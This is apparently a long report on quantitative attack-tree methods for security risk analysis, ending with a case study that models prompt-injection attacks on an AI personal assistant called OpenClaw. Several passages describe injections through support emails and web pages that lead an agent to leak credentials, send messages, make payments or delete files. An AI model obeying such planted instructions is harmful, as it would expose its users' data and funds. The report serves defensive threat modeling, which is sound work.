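|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 40.5% | +$319,000 |
| X | $2,000,000 | 20.25% | −$896,000 |
| Y | $1,000,000 | 40.5% | +$219,000 |

A package is worth buying if it prevents a loss greater than its price, and it prevents a loss only by making an attack unprofitable. Package X is worth buying because it prevents a $6 million loss for $2 million. Package Y reduces the attacker's expected profit by $100,000, but the attack still pays, so Y is worth nothing under this rule.

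The tree comes from a real company's risk analysis, but Buldas and colleagues simplified it and changed all the figures to protect the company's identity. They say the figures rest on expert judgment rather than studies, and argue that estimates to the nearest order of magnitude are often enough. Such estimates are enough at the OR node, where robbery is several hundred times as profitable as the network attack, but not at the root. If the robber's chance of getting in were 43% rather than 50%, the attack would be unprofitable and the company wouldn't need either package.

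The verdict on package X also depends on when the competitor spends the money. The formula charges $1 million for developing the product even if the robbery fails and there is no code to develop. A sensible competitor would wait. The robbery costs $211,000, including expected penalties, and with the code in hand, development has an expected profit of 0.9 × ($6 million − $1 million) − $1 million = $3.5 million. With package X in place, the robbery works 22.5% of the time, so the outcome is:

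0.225 × 3,500,000 − 211,000 = +$576,500

The attack is still profitable, and the company has spent $2 million on a package of defenses that doesn't deter it. Later models calculate an upper limit on the profit of an attacker who can adapt during the attack. Someone who plants instructions for an agent can adapt in this way, by waiting until the first step has worked before preparing the later ones.

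### The price of an exact answer

Jürgenson and Willemson (2008), in *Computing Exact Outcomes of Multi-Parameter Attack Trees*, found three faults in this tree calculation. One is that it credits every option at an OR node with the full gains, even when the rest of the attack will probably fail. Suppose a goal is worth $10,000 and requires a free step that works 10% of the time. It also requires either a reliable step (90%, at $1,000) or a cheap one (50%, at $100). At the OR node, the reliable step looks better, at $8,000 against $4,900. But at the root:

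- with the reliable step, 0.1 × 0.9 × 10,000 − 1,000 = −$100
- with the cheap step, 0.1 × 0.5 × 10,000 − 100 = +$400

The calculation chooses the reliable step and concludes that the attack doesn't pay, although a profitable version of it exists.

The calculation also limits the attacker to one option at each OR node. In an example from the 2008 paper, a goal worth 10,000 requires step C and either A or B. Each step has an 80% chance of success and costs 1,100, including expected penalties. Trying A and C gives an expected profit of 0.64 × 10,000 − 2,200 = 4,200. Also trying B as a backup raises the chance of success from 64% to 76.8% and the expected profit to 4,380.

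The remaining fault is that the calculation can give equivalent trees different outcomes. "A, or both B and C" means the same as "A or B, and also A or C", but Jürgenson and Willemson get 8,000 for the first and 6,100 for the second, because A appears twice in the second and the attacker pays for it twice. (The paper gives A a 10% chance of success, but the results require 90%, so the 10% is probably a misprint.) The calculation therefore doesn't fit Mauw and Oostdijk's framework, in which equivalent trees must have equal values.

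For every set of steps that could reach the goal, Jürgenson and Willemson's method multiplies the probability of success by the gains and subtracts the expected expenses of all the steps. The attacker's outcome is the highest result, which doesn't depend on how the tree is drawn. They prove that this outcome is never lower than the one from the older calculation. The older calculation can therefore show that a system needs more protection but not that it has enough, which is what the software company wanted to know about package X.

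The exact method is slow because each additional leaf can double the number of sets. On a 2008 desktop computer, trees with many more than 20 leaves were impractical. In tests on 500 random trees, the older calculation found the same best attack as the exact method only 17.4% of the time. That figure depends on how the trees were generated: gains ranged up to a million while costs and penalties stayed below a thousand, so it was usually worth trying every alternative. An attack by email on an agent might have similarly low costs and penalties relative to its gains, though a real robbery does not.

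### Damage within a budget

Defenders can't easily estimate an attacker's profit, but they may know what a break-in would cost their organization. *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2023) therefore calculates the most damage an attacker can do on a given budget. The model requires a cost for each leaf and a damage figure for each node where harm occurs. These include nodes below the root, because an attack can do damage even if it fails, as when a thief blows up a cash machine but doesn't get the money.

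Their example is a factory. An attacker can stop production with a cyberattack, at a cost of 1, or by destroying the production robot, which means forcing a way in (2) and planting a bomb (3). The forced entry does $10,000 of damage, losing the robot another $100,000, and stopping production another $200,000. There are eight combinations of steps, but only four are on the Pareto front, meaning that no other combination does at least as much damage for the same cost or less:

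| Attacker's cost | Attack | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | $0 |
| 1 | Cyberattack | $200,000 |
| 3 | Cyberattack and forced entry | $210,000 |
| 5 | Forced entry and bomb | $310,000 |

A bottom-up calculation of the front has to track whether an attack reaches each node, as well as the attack's cost and damage. Planting the bomb costs 3 and does no damage by itself, so an algorithm that compared only cost and damage would discard it and miss the $310,000 attack. For trees with shared steps, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga turn the problem into linear equations and inequalities for a standard solver.

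The method can also use probabilities. If the forced entry works 90% of the time and the bomb 40%, the expected damage of the last attack is 0.9 × $10,000 + 0.36 × $300,000 = $117,000. (The paper gives 112 instead of 117 because it swaps the damage from two possible results.) But the paper gives no efficient method for a tree with both probabilities and shared steps, and an agent's tree is likely to have both.

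They tried the analysis on two trees from earlier papers. The larger one, with 22 leaves, covers attacks on a wireless network that tracks giant pandas in a Chinese reserve. Checking all of the about 4 million combinations took 34 hours, while the bottom-up method took 0.044 seconds. When the analysis allowed for steps that could fail, the times were 49 hours and 0.047 seconds. Three attacks did a lot of damage at little cost: an insider leaking the pandas' locations, physical theft of the base station, and theft of its code. Every optimal attack included at least one of these three, and when steps could fail, every one included the insider.

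This is useful advice about what to protect first, though the model doesn't include what the protection would cost. The inputs are less reliable than the algorithm. The attackers' costs were grades from 1 to 5, which the calculation adds up as if they were money. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga derived the probabilities of success by converting the earlier paper's grades for the probability of *detection* to a scale from 0.1 to 0.9. They estimated the damage themselves from the economic value of pandas and the size of an average reserve. The insider's place in every optimal attack therefore depends partly on a five-point grade for the probability of detection.

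The other tree, for a data server behind a firewall, has shared steps. In place of monetary costs, it uses attack times based on a published model of similar attacks. Its damage scores combine lost revenue, downtime, embarrassment and other harms into one unitless number. The solver took 0.38 seconds, against 80 seconds for checking every combination. It found five optimal attacks, each containing the one before it, so the order of priority was clear, and the defender should start with the flaws in the file-transfer server.

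### What each defense budget buys

A defender with a limited budget also needs to know how much harder each purchase would make an attack. In *Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes (with Appendix)*, Copae, Soltani and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg assign attacker costs to the attacker's leaves and defender costs to the defender's leaves. The defender chooses first, then the attacker sees the choice and takes the cheapest attack that still works.

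Suppose two separate attacks cost 5 and 10, and the defenses against them cost 4 and 8. If the defender spends nothing, the attacker pays 5. If the defender spends 4 to block the cheaper attack, the attacker pays 10. Blocking both costs 12 and leaves no attack. Spending 8 to block only the second attack would be a waste, because the attacker could still use the first one for 5. Schneier's attack tree for a safe showed how much harder a break-in would become if the person with the combination got a raise. This model also includes the cost of the raise.

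The paper's case study is a tree for stealing money from a bank account, either at a cash machine or through online banking. The defender can cover the keypad for 30, require a code sent by text message for 20, or use a strong password. The online route needs both a username and a password, and a single phishing attack can get both, so phishing is a shared step. Copae, Soltani and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg calculate the front twice, first as if the attacker had to phish separately for each and then with phishing counted once:

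| Defender's budget | Attacker's cost, phishing counted twice | Attacker's cost, phishing counted once |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 80 |
| 20 | 90 | 90 |
| 30 | 150 | 90 |
| 50 | 165 | 140 |

The double counting leads to the wrong purchase. Under the first calculation, a defender with a budget of 30 would cover the keypad, expecting to raise the cost of the cheapest attack from 90 to 150. But if one phishing attack is enough, the cheapest attack is through online banking at 80, and it would still cost 80 with the keypad covered. Spending 20 on text-message codes instead would raise the attacker's minimum cost to 90.

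The attacker's costs in this tree come from an earlier paper and have no unit, and Copae and colleagues assigned the defender's costs themselves. The example therefore shows how a shared step can change a decision, but banks can't use it to decide how to spend their money. In the model, a defense always works unless the attacker disables it, which is not a safe assumption for a prompt injection filter.

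The analysis of shared steps uses a decision diagram like the one in the previous section, with all the questions about defenses before those about attacks. Trying every combination instead took nearly three hours for some trees with fewer than 50 nodes.

### Estimates with a margin of error

The models so far need exact numbers, which defenders rarely have. *QuADTool* (Dorfhuber, Eisentraut and colleagues, 2024) presents a program that accepts an estimate, a margin of error, and the chance that the true value lies outside that margin. For example, if an attack works in 233 of 1,000 trials, its leaf might have a probability of 23.3%, plus or minus 2.6 points, with a 5% chance that the true value lies outside that range. The program then calculates a margin and a confidence level for the root, so a defender can see whether the data are good enough for a decision.

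They demonstrate it on a tree for gaining access to a digital power meter. The attacker can get the credentials in three ways, which work 24%, 65% and 73% of the time. The attacker then has to enter them, which works 99% of the time, and the meter must not have additional authentication, which half of the meters do. With exact numbers, the probability of success is:

(1 − 0.76 × 0.35 × 0.27) × 0.99 × 0.5 = 45.9%

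Dorfhuber and colleagues then simulated 1,000 trials for each leaf and used the results in place of the true values. The program's estimate was 45.6%, plus or minus 13 points. The confidence level for that range was only 77%, because all five leaves have to fall within their 95% intervals at once, and 0.95⁵ is 0.77. For a tree with 16 leaves, it would be 44%. An analyst could raise it back to 95% by using 99.7% intervals on the leaves, which are about one and a half times as wide.

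The margin is also wider than the inputs require, although Dorfhuber and colleagues describe it as the tightest possible. Setting every leaf to the end of its range that is worst for the attacker, then to the end that is best, gives limits of 41.8% and 49.5% with the same confidence. Most of the excess comes from the program's rule for OR nodes. If two options each work 50% of the time, give or take 3 points, the chance that at least one works is 75%, give or take 3 points. The program's rule gives a margin of 9 points. A defender who wants to know whether an attack is more likely than not to succeed can conclude from the direct calculation that it is not, but can't tell from the program's result.

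Margins of error are especially useful for a rule like the profit test. If the 10% probability in the first example came from 1,000 trials, its 95% interval would run from 8.1% to 11.9%, and the attacker's result would range from a loss of about $2,900 to a profit of about $2,700. If the observed rate stayed at 10%, it would take roughly 770,000 trials to be confident that the true probability was below the break-even point. It would be better to conclude from the first 1,000 trials that the attack roughly breaks even and that the defender shouldn't rely on attackers staying away.

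Dorfhuber and colleagues chose the share of meters with additional authentication and took the power meter's other probabilities from an earlier paper. The trials were simulated, so the example tests the arithmetic but provides no evidence about real meters. Such intervals cover only the error from having a limited number of trials, not the error from tests that differ from real use or from attackers who improve. When there are no trials, an analyst can use fuzzy numbers, which grade how plausible each possible value is. *Fuzzy quantitative attack tree analysis* (Dang, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2024) gives a bottom-up algorithm for these, but its result is a graded range with no stated chance of containing the true value.

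Calculations with intervals are fast enough to be practical. On more than 600 random trees with up to 1,355 nodes, QuADTool's longest calculation took 1.2 seconds.

### Attackers who don't want money

The profit test works only if attackers want a profit. Buldas and colleagues concede that terrorism doesn't fit their model, but cite a 2004 survey that linked terrorists to only 1% of threats to information systems. They suggest putting a price on other motives, such as the wish to cause fear or to win recognition among hackers.

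Some evidence about the motives of people who attack agents comes from Google's scan of the public web. Google searched for common prompt-injection phrases, used its Gemini model to classify each candidate by intent, and then had people review the results. The scan mostly found individual website owners who seemed to be running experiments or playing pranks, according to the excerpts in *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* (2026). Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* lists more serious aims, including manipulating search results, stealing data such as access keys, and deleting all the files on a user's machine. Attackers can profit from the first two but usually not from deleting a stranger's files.

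A search for known phrases on public pages will miss careful attackers and anything sent by email, so the scan can't show how common each motive is overall. It does show that people attack without prospect of profit. If a prankster gains zero dollars, the formula always gives a negative outcome and classes the prank as unlikely. An analyst could put a dollar value on the fun, but without independent evidence for that value, the analyst could pick one to explain any attack after the fact. Governments have other motives, and TechTarget's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* reports that in 2026, Verizon's annual study of data breaches documented its first state-sponsored attack carried out by AI.

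Package X is worth its $2 million price if it deters the attacker, but that depends on the premise that the attacker acts only for profit. Someone who wants to harm the software company will attack even at a loss. Against that attacker, package X cuts the chance of success from 40.5% to 20.25%, which reduces the company's expected loss from $2.43 million to about $1.2 million. The saving of about $1.2 million is less than the price of the package.

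Even for attackers motivated by money, the test may rule out few attacks. *When Should You Defend Your Classifier* (2021), a study of inputs designed to fool machine-learning systems, finds that if penalties are negligible and rewards far exceed costs, a rational attacker will attack even with a slight chance of success. In the formula of Buldas and his co-authors, an attack without penalties pays whenever its probability of success, p, is greater than Costs ÷ Gains. An attack that costs $10 and could earn $10,000 breaks even if it works once in a thousand attempts. Google expects costs to fall further as attackers automate their work with agents, and it found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025.

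Other models give the attacker different motives. Willemson (2010) describes a model where the attacker first maximizes the chance of success and only then considers profit. *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (2019) represents the attacker's preferences, including attitudes to risk, with a utility function. A utility function can describe almost any attacker, but the analyst has to build it from the defender's judgments about the attacker, which adds another set of estimates.

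Attackers may also be less thorough than these models assume. *On Bounded Rationality in Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (2016) compares ways to protect power lines. When less sophisticated attackers were the more likely kind, a defense designed with them in mind protected a different line and gave the defender a 78% higher expected utility than one designed for perfectly rational attackers.

The models based on Pareto fronts need less information about the attacker's motives. A cost-damage front shows the most damage anyone can do on a given budget, so it covers vandals as well as thieves. A front between the attacker's and the defender's costs assumes that the attacker will choose the cheapest attack that works, but a vandal with money to spare may prefer a more expensive one that does more harm.

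## Studies of people who build, read and estimate trees

Every model of attackers' profits and defenders' budgets starts from a finished tree with numbers on its leaves. People have to draw that tree, supply the numbers and read the result. In experiments, people have generally liked attack trees and found more threats with them than with one common alternative, but many misread the trees. A case study of a cash machine shows that it is harder to establish whether their numbers are any good.

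### Liking a tree and reading it

Schiele and Gadyatskaya (2025), in *A limited technical background is sufficient for attack-defense tree acceptability*, studied 102 students at Leiden University. The 53 computer science students averaged three years of programming experience. The other 49, who mostly studied law, governance or policy, averaged two and a half months. Both groups attended the same 90-minute lecture. Afterwards, 64 students took an optional quiz about four published trees of increasing complexity, and a homework assignment gave students four weeks to draw three trees.

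Of the 88 students who answered the question, 77 agreed that trees are useful for communicating attack scenarios, and most said they would like to see them again. As the trees in the quiz got more complex, though, the number of students who found them easy to understand fell from 57 of 63 for the first tree to 27 of 60 for the last.

The quiz also tested whether they could read the trees:

| Topic of the questions | Law and policy students, correct | Computer science students, correct |
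|---|---|---|
| Root node | 91% | 89% |
| Leaf nodes | 40% | 70% |
| Defense nodes | 51% | 61% |
| Attack vectors (combinations of steps that reach the goal) | 34% | 45% |
| Levels of abstraction | 26% | 37% |

Only the difference on leaf nodes was statistically significant. Schiele and Gadyatskaya conclude that trees are highly effective for both groups and that technical background doesn't seem to matter. The results support the conclusion about background better than the one about effectiveness. Two groups can get similar scores because both find the task hard, and neither group got even half of the answers about attack vectors right.

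Some of the mistakes may be about vocabulary. In an attack-defense tree, a node whose only child is a countermeasure still counts as a leaf, which a beginner can easily get wrong. Each topic also had only one to four questions, so a single confusing question could lower a score a lot. But attack vectors are the main thing a tree is supposed to show, and a manager who can't work them out has to rely on someone else's interpretation of the tree.

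The students did better at drawing. When they turned a written description into a tree, 57 of the 89 trees matched the original on all seven features the researchers counted, such as the number of attack nodes and AND nodes, though trees with the same counts can still differ. For the last tree, the students chose their own scenario. A researcher judged 58 of 87 of these to be largely complete, but only 43 to be largely cohesive, meaning that they broke the goals down sensibly. The students who took part had better course grades than those who didn't, so a whole class might do worse.

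Schiele and Gadyatskaya counted giving a node two parents as a mistake, because the usual rules for attack-defense trees allow only one. But the algorithms for shared steps use a node with two parents to represent a single phishing attack that gets both a username and a password. A student who drew the tree this way may have understood the attack better than the usual rules let them show.

*Evaluating the understandability and user acceptance of Attack-Defense Trees* (Broccia, ter Beek and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 25 people and a repeat with 49, all with technical backgrounds. Schiele and Gadyatskaya summarize the results as showing a good level of understanding and acceptance. In the first experiment, described in *Assessing the Understandability and Acceptance of Attack-Defense Trees for Modelling Security Requirements* (2024), participants watched a training video and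 then answered questions about fragments of trees, so the tasks may have been easier than the Leiden quiz.

Attack graphs, which lay out the routes an attacker can take, may be better than trees for following an attack from start to finish. In a bachelor's thesis, Gerritse (2026) had 36 people compare attack graphs with attack-defense trees. They tended to find the trees clearer for the big picture and the graphs clearer for following a path. These are opinions rather than test scores, but they fit the low marks for attack vectors in Leiden. In an earlier test of 63 people, Lallie and colleagues found that participants did better with attack graphs than with fault trees.

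In Lallie's experiment, participants with a computer science background also did much better than the others on both kinds of diagram. Schiele and Gadyatskaya think this is because of the labels. Two of Lallie's fault trees used terms like "sshd_bof(1,2)", while the Leiden quiz deliberately avoided jargon. None of these experiments used a tree for an AI agent, and such a tree would be full of terms like "indirect prompt injection" and "tool permissions". A manager who has to approve the agent's access to the company's email might need more than a short lecture on AND and OR nodes to understand the tree.

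### Finding more threats

A tree can be popular and readable without helping anyone find an attack they would otherwise have missed. The best evidence that trees do help comes from comparisons with misuse cases, which describe step by step how somebody could use a system to cause harm. Opdahl and Sindre ran the first such comparison, with students. Schiele and Gadyatskaya report that the 63 participants did better with attack trees but had similar opinions of the two methods, so asking which they preferred would not have revealed the difference.

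In *Comparing attack trees and misuse cases in an industrial setting* (2014), Karpati, Redda and colleagues repeated the comparison with practitioners at their own workplaces. The practitioners also tended to identify more threats with attack trees, but they found more of the threats that belong to the early stages of development with misuse cases.

These experiments compared trees with only one other method, on ordinary systems. They don't show that trees would beat a checklist or a good tester working without a diagram. They also counted the threats that people wrote down, whereas a red team cares about attacks that work. To find out whether trees help with agents, researchers would have to repeat the comparison on agents and then try the attacks.

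A method can also help people find more threats but still leave many undiscovered. STRIDE, the most widely used method, prompts analysts with six types of threat, such as tampering and information disclosure. In an experiment by Scandariato and colleagues, computer science students who used STRIDE listed mostly real threats but missed many others. Wuyts and colleagues found the same pattern with LINDDUN, a privacy method that comes with a catalogue of ready-made threat trees. Schiele and Gadyatskaya, who summarize both studies, note that participants thought the catalogue was useful.

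An existing tree can serve as a checklist. Shostack advises analysts to ask at each node whether the problem, or a variant of it, affects their system. But Shostack warns that writing a tree for others to use is hard even for security experts.

Instructions might make trees easier to build. Sonderen (2019), in *A Manual for Attack Trees*, had people who knew a system well build trees without a manual and then with one, and they were better at discovering attacks with the manual. Since they used it second, some of the improvement may have come from practice. Sonderen found that handling the levels of abstraction carefully matters most for a well-structured tree. The Leiden students scored lowest on that topic.

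### A tree for one cash machine

Student exercises take an afternoon or a few weeks of homework, and nobody has to rely on the result. Fraile, Ford and colleagues (2016), in *Using attack-defense trees to analyze threats and countermeasures in an ATM*, give a better idea of the work a real tree takes. They modeled a single cash machine in a gas station. Two industry experts and two academics who specialized in attack trees each spent six days on it, after the owner of the case study had spent ten days collecting data and preparing documents. The total was 34 person-days for what they call a relatively small case, although learning the method took much of that time.

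The team started from the categories in published reports on cash-machine crime, which gave them a list of known attacks to check the tree against. They then listed the combinations of steps the tree allowed and found at least one serious mistake. Most attacks on cash machines have both a physical and a digital part, so the team had made the root an AND node with a physical attack and a digital attack as its children. As a result, some combinations required the attacker to use explosives and malware at the same time. The team changed the root to an OR node and accepted that some "digital" attacks would contain physical steps.

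Checks like this get harder as the tree grows. The branch for attackers who open the machine and connect their own device contains 900 attack vectors. Checking them at one minute each would take 15 hours. Software can list the combinations, but a person still has to judge whether they make sense. Checking for expected attacks also can't reveal attacks that nobody thought of.

Adding the defenses was harder than drawing the attacks. For example, the team never found a good place in the tree for blocking a stolen card, which doesn't prevent the theft. Insurance reduces the bank's loss without making an attack less likely, so the team gave it a value of zero. The same problem would arise in an agent's tree with a feature that lets users reverse a payment, which may be one of their most valuable defenses.

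The team also found that a large tree is hard to extend, especially for someone who returns to it after a long time. Notes on the nodes help a little. Banks log every attack on a cash machine, but the method has no way to feed those logs into the tree, so someone has to update the tree by hand. An agent's tree could need frequent updates, because each new tool or permission might create new branches.

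Fraile and colleagues were nonetheless positive about the method. The tree helped people from different backgrounds discuss the same attacks. The first version was slow to build, but after that they could quickly try out changes to the defenses. Trees are therefore better suited to systems that stay the same long enough for people to reuse the work.

### Experts without a fixed method

Two members of the cash-machine team, Gadyatskaya and Trujillo-Rasua, later argued in *New Directions in Attack Tree Research* (2017) that research on attack trees had drifted away from what practitioners need. They observed that theorists like large, complete trees, while practitioners want trees small enough to understand. Theorists define a tree by its leaves, but people building one start from the goal and work down. There were no precise guidelines on how to structure a tree, label its nodes or deal with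 repeated steps. One practitioner described an attack tree simply as a "mind map", which is a fair description when the tree isn't used for calculations.

Wideł, Audinot and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond 2014*, agree that real trees tend to be large and that drawing them by hand is tedious and error-prone. They survey methods that generate trees partly or fully automatically. Some of these start from a model of the system, which somebody has to build and maintain instead. The tree will then omit any attack that depends on something the model leaves out.

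More recent interviews suggest that many experts don't follow a set method. Thompson, McLaughlin and colleagues (2024), in *There are rabbit holes I want to go down...*, interviewed 12 security experts who work for or with makers of medical devices. Regulators require these companies to model threats but don't prescribe a method. Each expert looked for threats and defenses in two of three invented devices: an insulin pump, a surgical robot and a DNA sequencer.

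The experts kept switching strategies. They sometimes started with a threat, but they also worked back from a defense or a concern about patient safety. Some followed a typical use of the device, such as a nurse's routine, and asked what could go wrong. Personal experience strongly influenced their ideas, particularly about defenses. Shreeve and colleagues had also seen several participants in a tabletop cybersecurity game choose defenses before considering the risks.

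Thompson and colleagues set out to describe what experts do, and they say their study can't test which approach is more effective or how common each one is. These findings therefore don't show that working from the top down is worse. The study does suggest that a team may find its attacks in some other way and draw the tree afterwards to organize them. The tree could still help the team spot gaps.

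People also differ in what they produce. Thompson and colleagues cite an experiment by Shull and colleagues in which practitioners and novices modeled threats to two systems. Even people who used the same method got widely different results. Thompson and colleagues also cite a study by Van Landuyt and Joosen, which found that the assumptions people made while using STRIDE mostly served to rule out threats and save time. If an analyst rules out a threat this way while drawing a tree, the tree will have no branch for it and no sign that anyone considered it.

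There is some evidence that thorough design and threat modeling make code more secure. Fulton and colleagues had 14 student teams design and build a secure hub for connected devices, and the teams with more thorough designs and threat models wrote code with fewer vulnerabilities. But better programmers may also be more thorough, and the study was about threat modeling in general rather than attack trees.

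None of these studies shows how many organizations use attack trees. Schiele and Gadyatskaya call trees popular because textbooks, government agencies and industry bodies describe or recommend them, but that doesn't show that people draw them. Even simple methods seem to be rare in open-source software. For *Threat modeling is very formal, it's very technical, and also very hard to do correctly*, Kaur, Powers and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 developers, nearly all of whom took an informal, ad hoc approach. Most lacked the time, expertise or tools for anything more systematic, and many overestimated what their existing practices achieved.

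The cash-machine team, the medical-device experts and the open-source developers all worked on conventional systems. People who build agents may work differently, but they have the same reasons to skip a method that takes four people six days.

### Checking the numbers

Someone also has to assign values to the leaves. In *Attribute Decoration of Attack–Defense Trees*, a case study of a warehouse that tracks its goods with radio tags, Bagnato, Kordy and colleagues (2012) say that these values usually come from people's estimates and records of past events. Experts may disagree with each other, or they may agree and all be wrong, and these two problems are easy to confuse. An expert is well calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the steps they give a 30% chance of success do succeed.

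The cash-machine study includes a comparison with actual events. The attack is card skimming, in which criminals attach a device that copies customers' cards. The team's domain expert gave an 85% probability to installing the skimmer and 100% to cloning the card afterwards. On the defenders' side, chip technology had a 20% chance of stopping the attack and contactless use a 60% chance. Special anti-skimming devices got zero because the bank hadn't installed any. The probability that at least one defense works is:

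1 − (0.8 × 0.4) = 68%

The attack therefore succeeds with probability 0.85 × 1 × 0.32 = 27.2%. The team used crime records and industry surveys to estimate the true probability at around 30%.

The closeness of the tree's 27% to the 30% from the records isn't an independent test of the tree, although Fraile and colleagues take it as a sign that the tree and the data are consistent. Their procedure was to compare the two results and, if they were far apart, change the tree or the estimates until they agreed. The same team also produced the 30% figure by combining several sources. They define likelihood as the probability that an attack occurs but don't give a period, so readers can't tell whether 27% is the chance per year or per attempt, which would call for very different decisions.

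Even an exact match at the top wouldn't show that the leaves were right. Suppose criminals manage to install a skimmer only 34% of the time, and contactless use does nothing to stop them. With chip technology still at 20%, the result is 0.34 × 0.8 = 27.2%, the same as before. Removing the contactless function would raise the probability of a successful attack to 68% in the team's version but make no difference in this one. The bank would need to know which version is right before deciding whether to pay for contactless readers, and it couldn't find out from crime records that only contain the overall rate.

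The case also doesn't show how much experts disagree, because one person made the first estimates and the other three reviewed them. Reviewers who have already seen a figure of 85% may be reluctant to suggest 40%. In Shull's experiment, people varied widely in the threats they identified, but that doesn't show how much their probability estimates would differ.

Fraile and colleagues had more data than they expected, but often for nodes in the middle of the tree rather than the leaves. It was easier to find out how common a whole type of attack was than how often one of its steps succeeded. The usual calculation starts from the leaves and cannot use these numbers, so the team used them to check the expert's estimates. This is sensible, as long as nobody then counts the agreement as extra evidence that the estimates are right.

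### Whether the ranking survives

Defenders who only want to know which attack to deal with first may not need accurate probabilities, because the order of the attacks may be right even when all the numbers are wrong. This is plausible when the gaps are wide, as they were between the robbery and the network attack in the software company's tree.

Errors also cancel out when they affect both attacks equally. Suppose two attacks on an agent begin with the same injected instruction. Once the injection succeeds, the first attack gets the agent to send an email 40% of the time, and the second gets it to make a payment 10% of the time. The first attack is four times as likely to succeed as the second, whether the injection works half the time or one time in a hundred. An analyst can therefore rank the two without knowing how often the injection works, if the 40% and 10% figures are right.

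Errors compound quickly when attacks have separate steps. If every estimate could be off by a factor of two in either direction, the order of two single-step attacks is certain only if their estimates differ by more than a factor of four. If each attack has three steps that the other doesn't share, their overall estimates must differ by more than a factor of 64. This is the worst case, and in practice some errors will usually offset each other. Even so, the order of attacks becomes less certain as a tree gets more detailed.

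Experts can rank attacks in the wrong order even if they all overestimate every step by the same factor. Suppose they give a one-step attack a 30% chance of success and each step of a two-step attack a 60% chance. The two-step attack then seems more likely to succeed, at 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. If every estimate is 1.5 times the true value, the true chances are 20% for the one-step attack and 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% for the two-step attack. The experts ranked the individual steps correctly, but the order of the attacks is reversed because the error is multiplied in twice for the two-step attack.

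An analyst can find out which estimates matter most. Fraile and colleagues describe a sensitivity analysis, which involves changing one leaf's estimate slightly at a time and recalculating the tree. In the skimming example, changing the 60% for contactless use by ten percentage points in either direction gives a result between 20% and 34%. The same change to the 20% for chip technology gives a result between 24% and 31%, so it would make sense to improve the contactless estimate first. But that ranking depends on the other estimates being roughly right, and a sensitivity analysis doesn't reveal missing branches.

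The comparison with crime records can't show whether experts rank attacks correctly, because it covers only one attack. Better evidence would come from having several experts rank the same attacks before anyone tried them. This would be difficult with cash machines, but researchers can run the same attack on an agent in a test environment hundreds of times.

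## Case study: a personal assistant scored by expert ratings

Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026) drew attack trees for an AI agent and used expert ratings as the values. Their paper, *MATRA* ("Modeling Attacks and Threats for Risk Assessment"), adapts a general NIST guide to risk assessment. They didn't check the ratings by attacking a running agent, but they published their rules for combining them, so anyone can redo the calculation.

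### The assistant and the business

The agent is OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. It lets a single language model run shell commands, edit files, browse the web, send messages and search its own long-term memory. *Your Agent, Their Asset* calls OpenClaw the most widely deployed personal AI agent of early 2026.

A software developer runs an online booking platform alone, with help from an agent called OpenClaw. OpenClaw takes instructions from the developer through Telegram, a messaging app, and reads and answers customers' support emails. It can run any query on the platform's live database, which holds the customer records, bookings and invoices. The website, payment system and reports all use the same database. The agent's working folder contains a file with the database credentials and keys to other services. OpenClaw can run some of its tools in a sandbox, a container sealed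 off from the rest of the computer, but this is off by default and the developer hasn't turned it on.

The business is invented, so the judgments about harm that would normally come from its owner are presumably the researchers' own.

### From a diagram to a tree

The analyst starts with a data flow diagram, which shows the programs, data stores, outside parties and the routes between them. It also marks trust boundaries, where data passes between parts of the system that don't trust each other equally. The researchers used the OpenClaw diagram to list seven assets to protect, including the database, the messaging accounts and the platform's customers, whom an attacker could phish through the agent. The detail in the diagram that matters most later on is that the sandbox, when it is on, contains only the shell and file tools, so the messaging tool and the browser run outside it.

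Next, the owner rates how bad it would be to lose the confidentiality, integrity or availability of each asset. Low means quick recovery, and High means major disruption with a long or impossible recovery. This produced nine harmful scenarios. Eight have a High impact, and the ninth, in which an attacker poisons the agent's memory, has a Moderate impact.

The analyst then picks the threat sources that have both a believable motive and a way in. This case has four: a malicious customer with low technical capability, a competitor with moderate capability, an opportunistic outsider with capability between the two, and accidents. MATRA therefore assumes that the attackers want to attack, and its likelihood ratings cover only whether they would succeed.

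Each tree has four levels. The root is a harmful scenario, such as the theft of customer records. Below it are objectives, and the attacker has to achieve all of them. Each objective has techniques, which the analyst takes from public catalogs of attacks on language models, and each technique has vectors, which are specific ways to use it in this system. An injection through a support email is one vector, and an injection through a web page is another. (In MATRA, a vector is a single leaf, while the quiz in Leiden used "attack vector" for a whole combination of steps.)

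Every OpenClaw scenario has two objectives. In the attacks, the first is always to manipulate the model, and the second is to extract data, take an unauthorized action, or use up so many resources that a service stops.

### From ratings to a score

Each vector gets two grades. The first, capability fit, compares what the attacker can do with the skill that the vector requires:

| Attacker's capability | Vector needs low skill | Vector needs moderate skill | Vector needs high skill |
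|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High fit | Moderate fit | Low fit |
| Moderate | High fit | High fit | Moderate fit |
| High | High fit | High fit | High fit |

The second, residual likelihood, is the chance that the vector still works given the controls already in place. If no control applies, it is High. Another table combines the two grades into a likelihood for the vector:

| Capability fit | Low residual likelihood | Moderate residual likelihood | High residual likelihood |
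|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Moderate | Low | Moderate | High |
| High | Moderate | High | High |

MATRA sets the likelihood of each objective to that of its most likely vector, because the attacker will choose the easiest one. The scenario then gets the lowest likelihood among its objectives, because the attacker needs them all. If the best way to manipulate the model has a High likelihood and the best way to get data out has a Low one, the scenario's likelihood is Low.

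This rule uses only the order of the grades, so the numbers assigned to them don't matter. Both operators are also idempotent, so an injection can appear in several branches without distorting the result. But if the result is used in place of a probability, it is too high when an attack needs several independent objectives and too low when one of them can be achieved in many ways.

The last step multiplies likelihood by impact, with Low, Moderate and High as 1, 2 and 3. A score of 9 is "very high" risk, 6 is "high", 3 and 4 are "moderate", 2 is "low" and 1 is "very low". The order of the scores depends on the numbers chosen. High likelihood with Low impact scores 3, below the 4 for two Moderates, but if High were 5, the first combination would score 5 and rank higher. MATRA labels both risks "moderate", so their order doesn't matter to people who use only the label.

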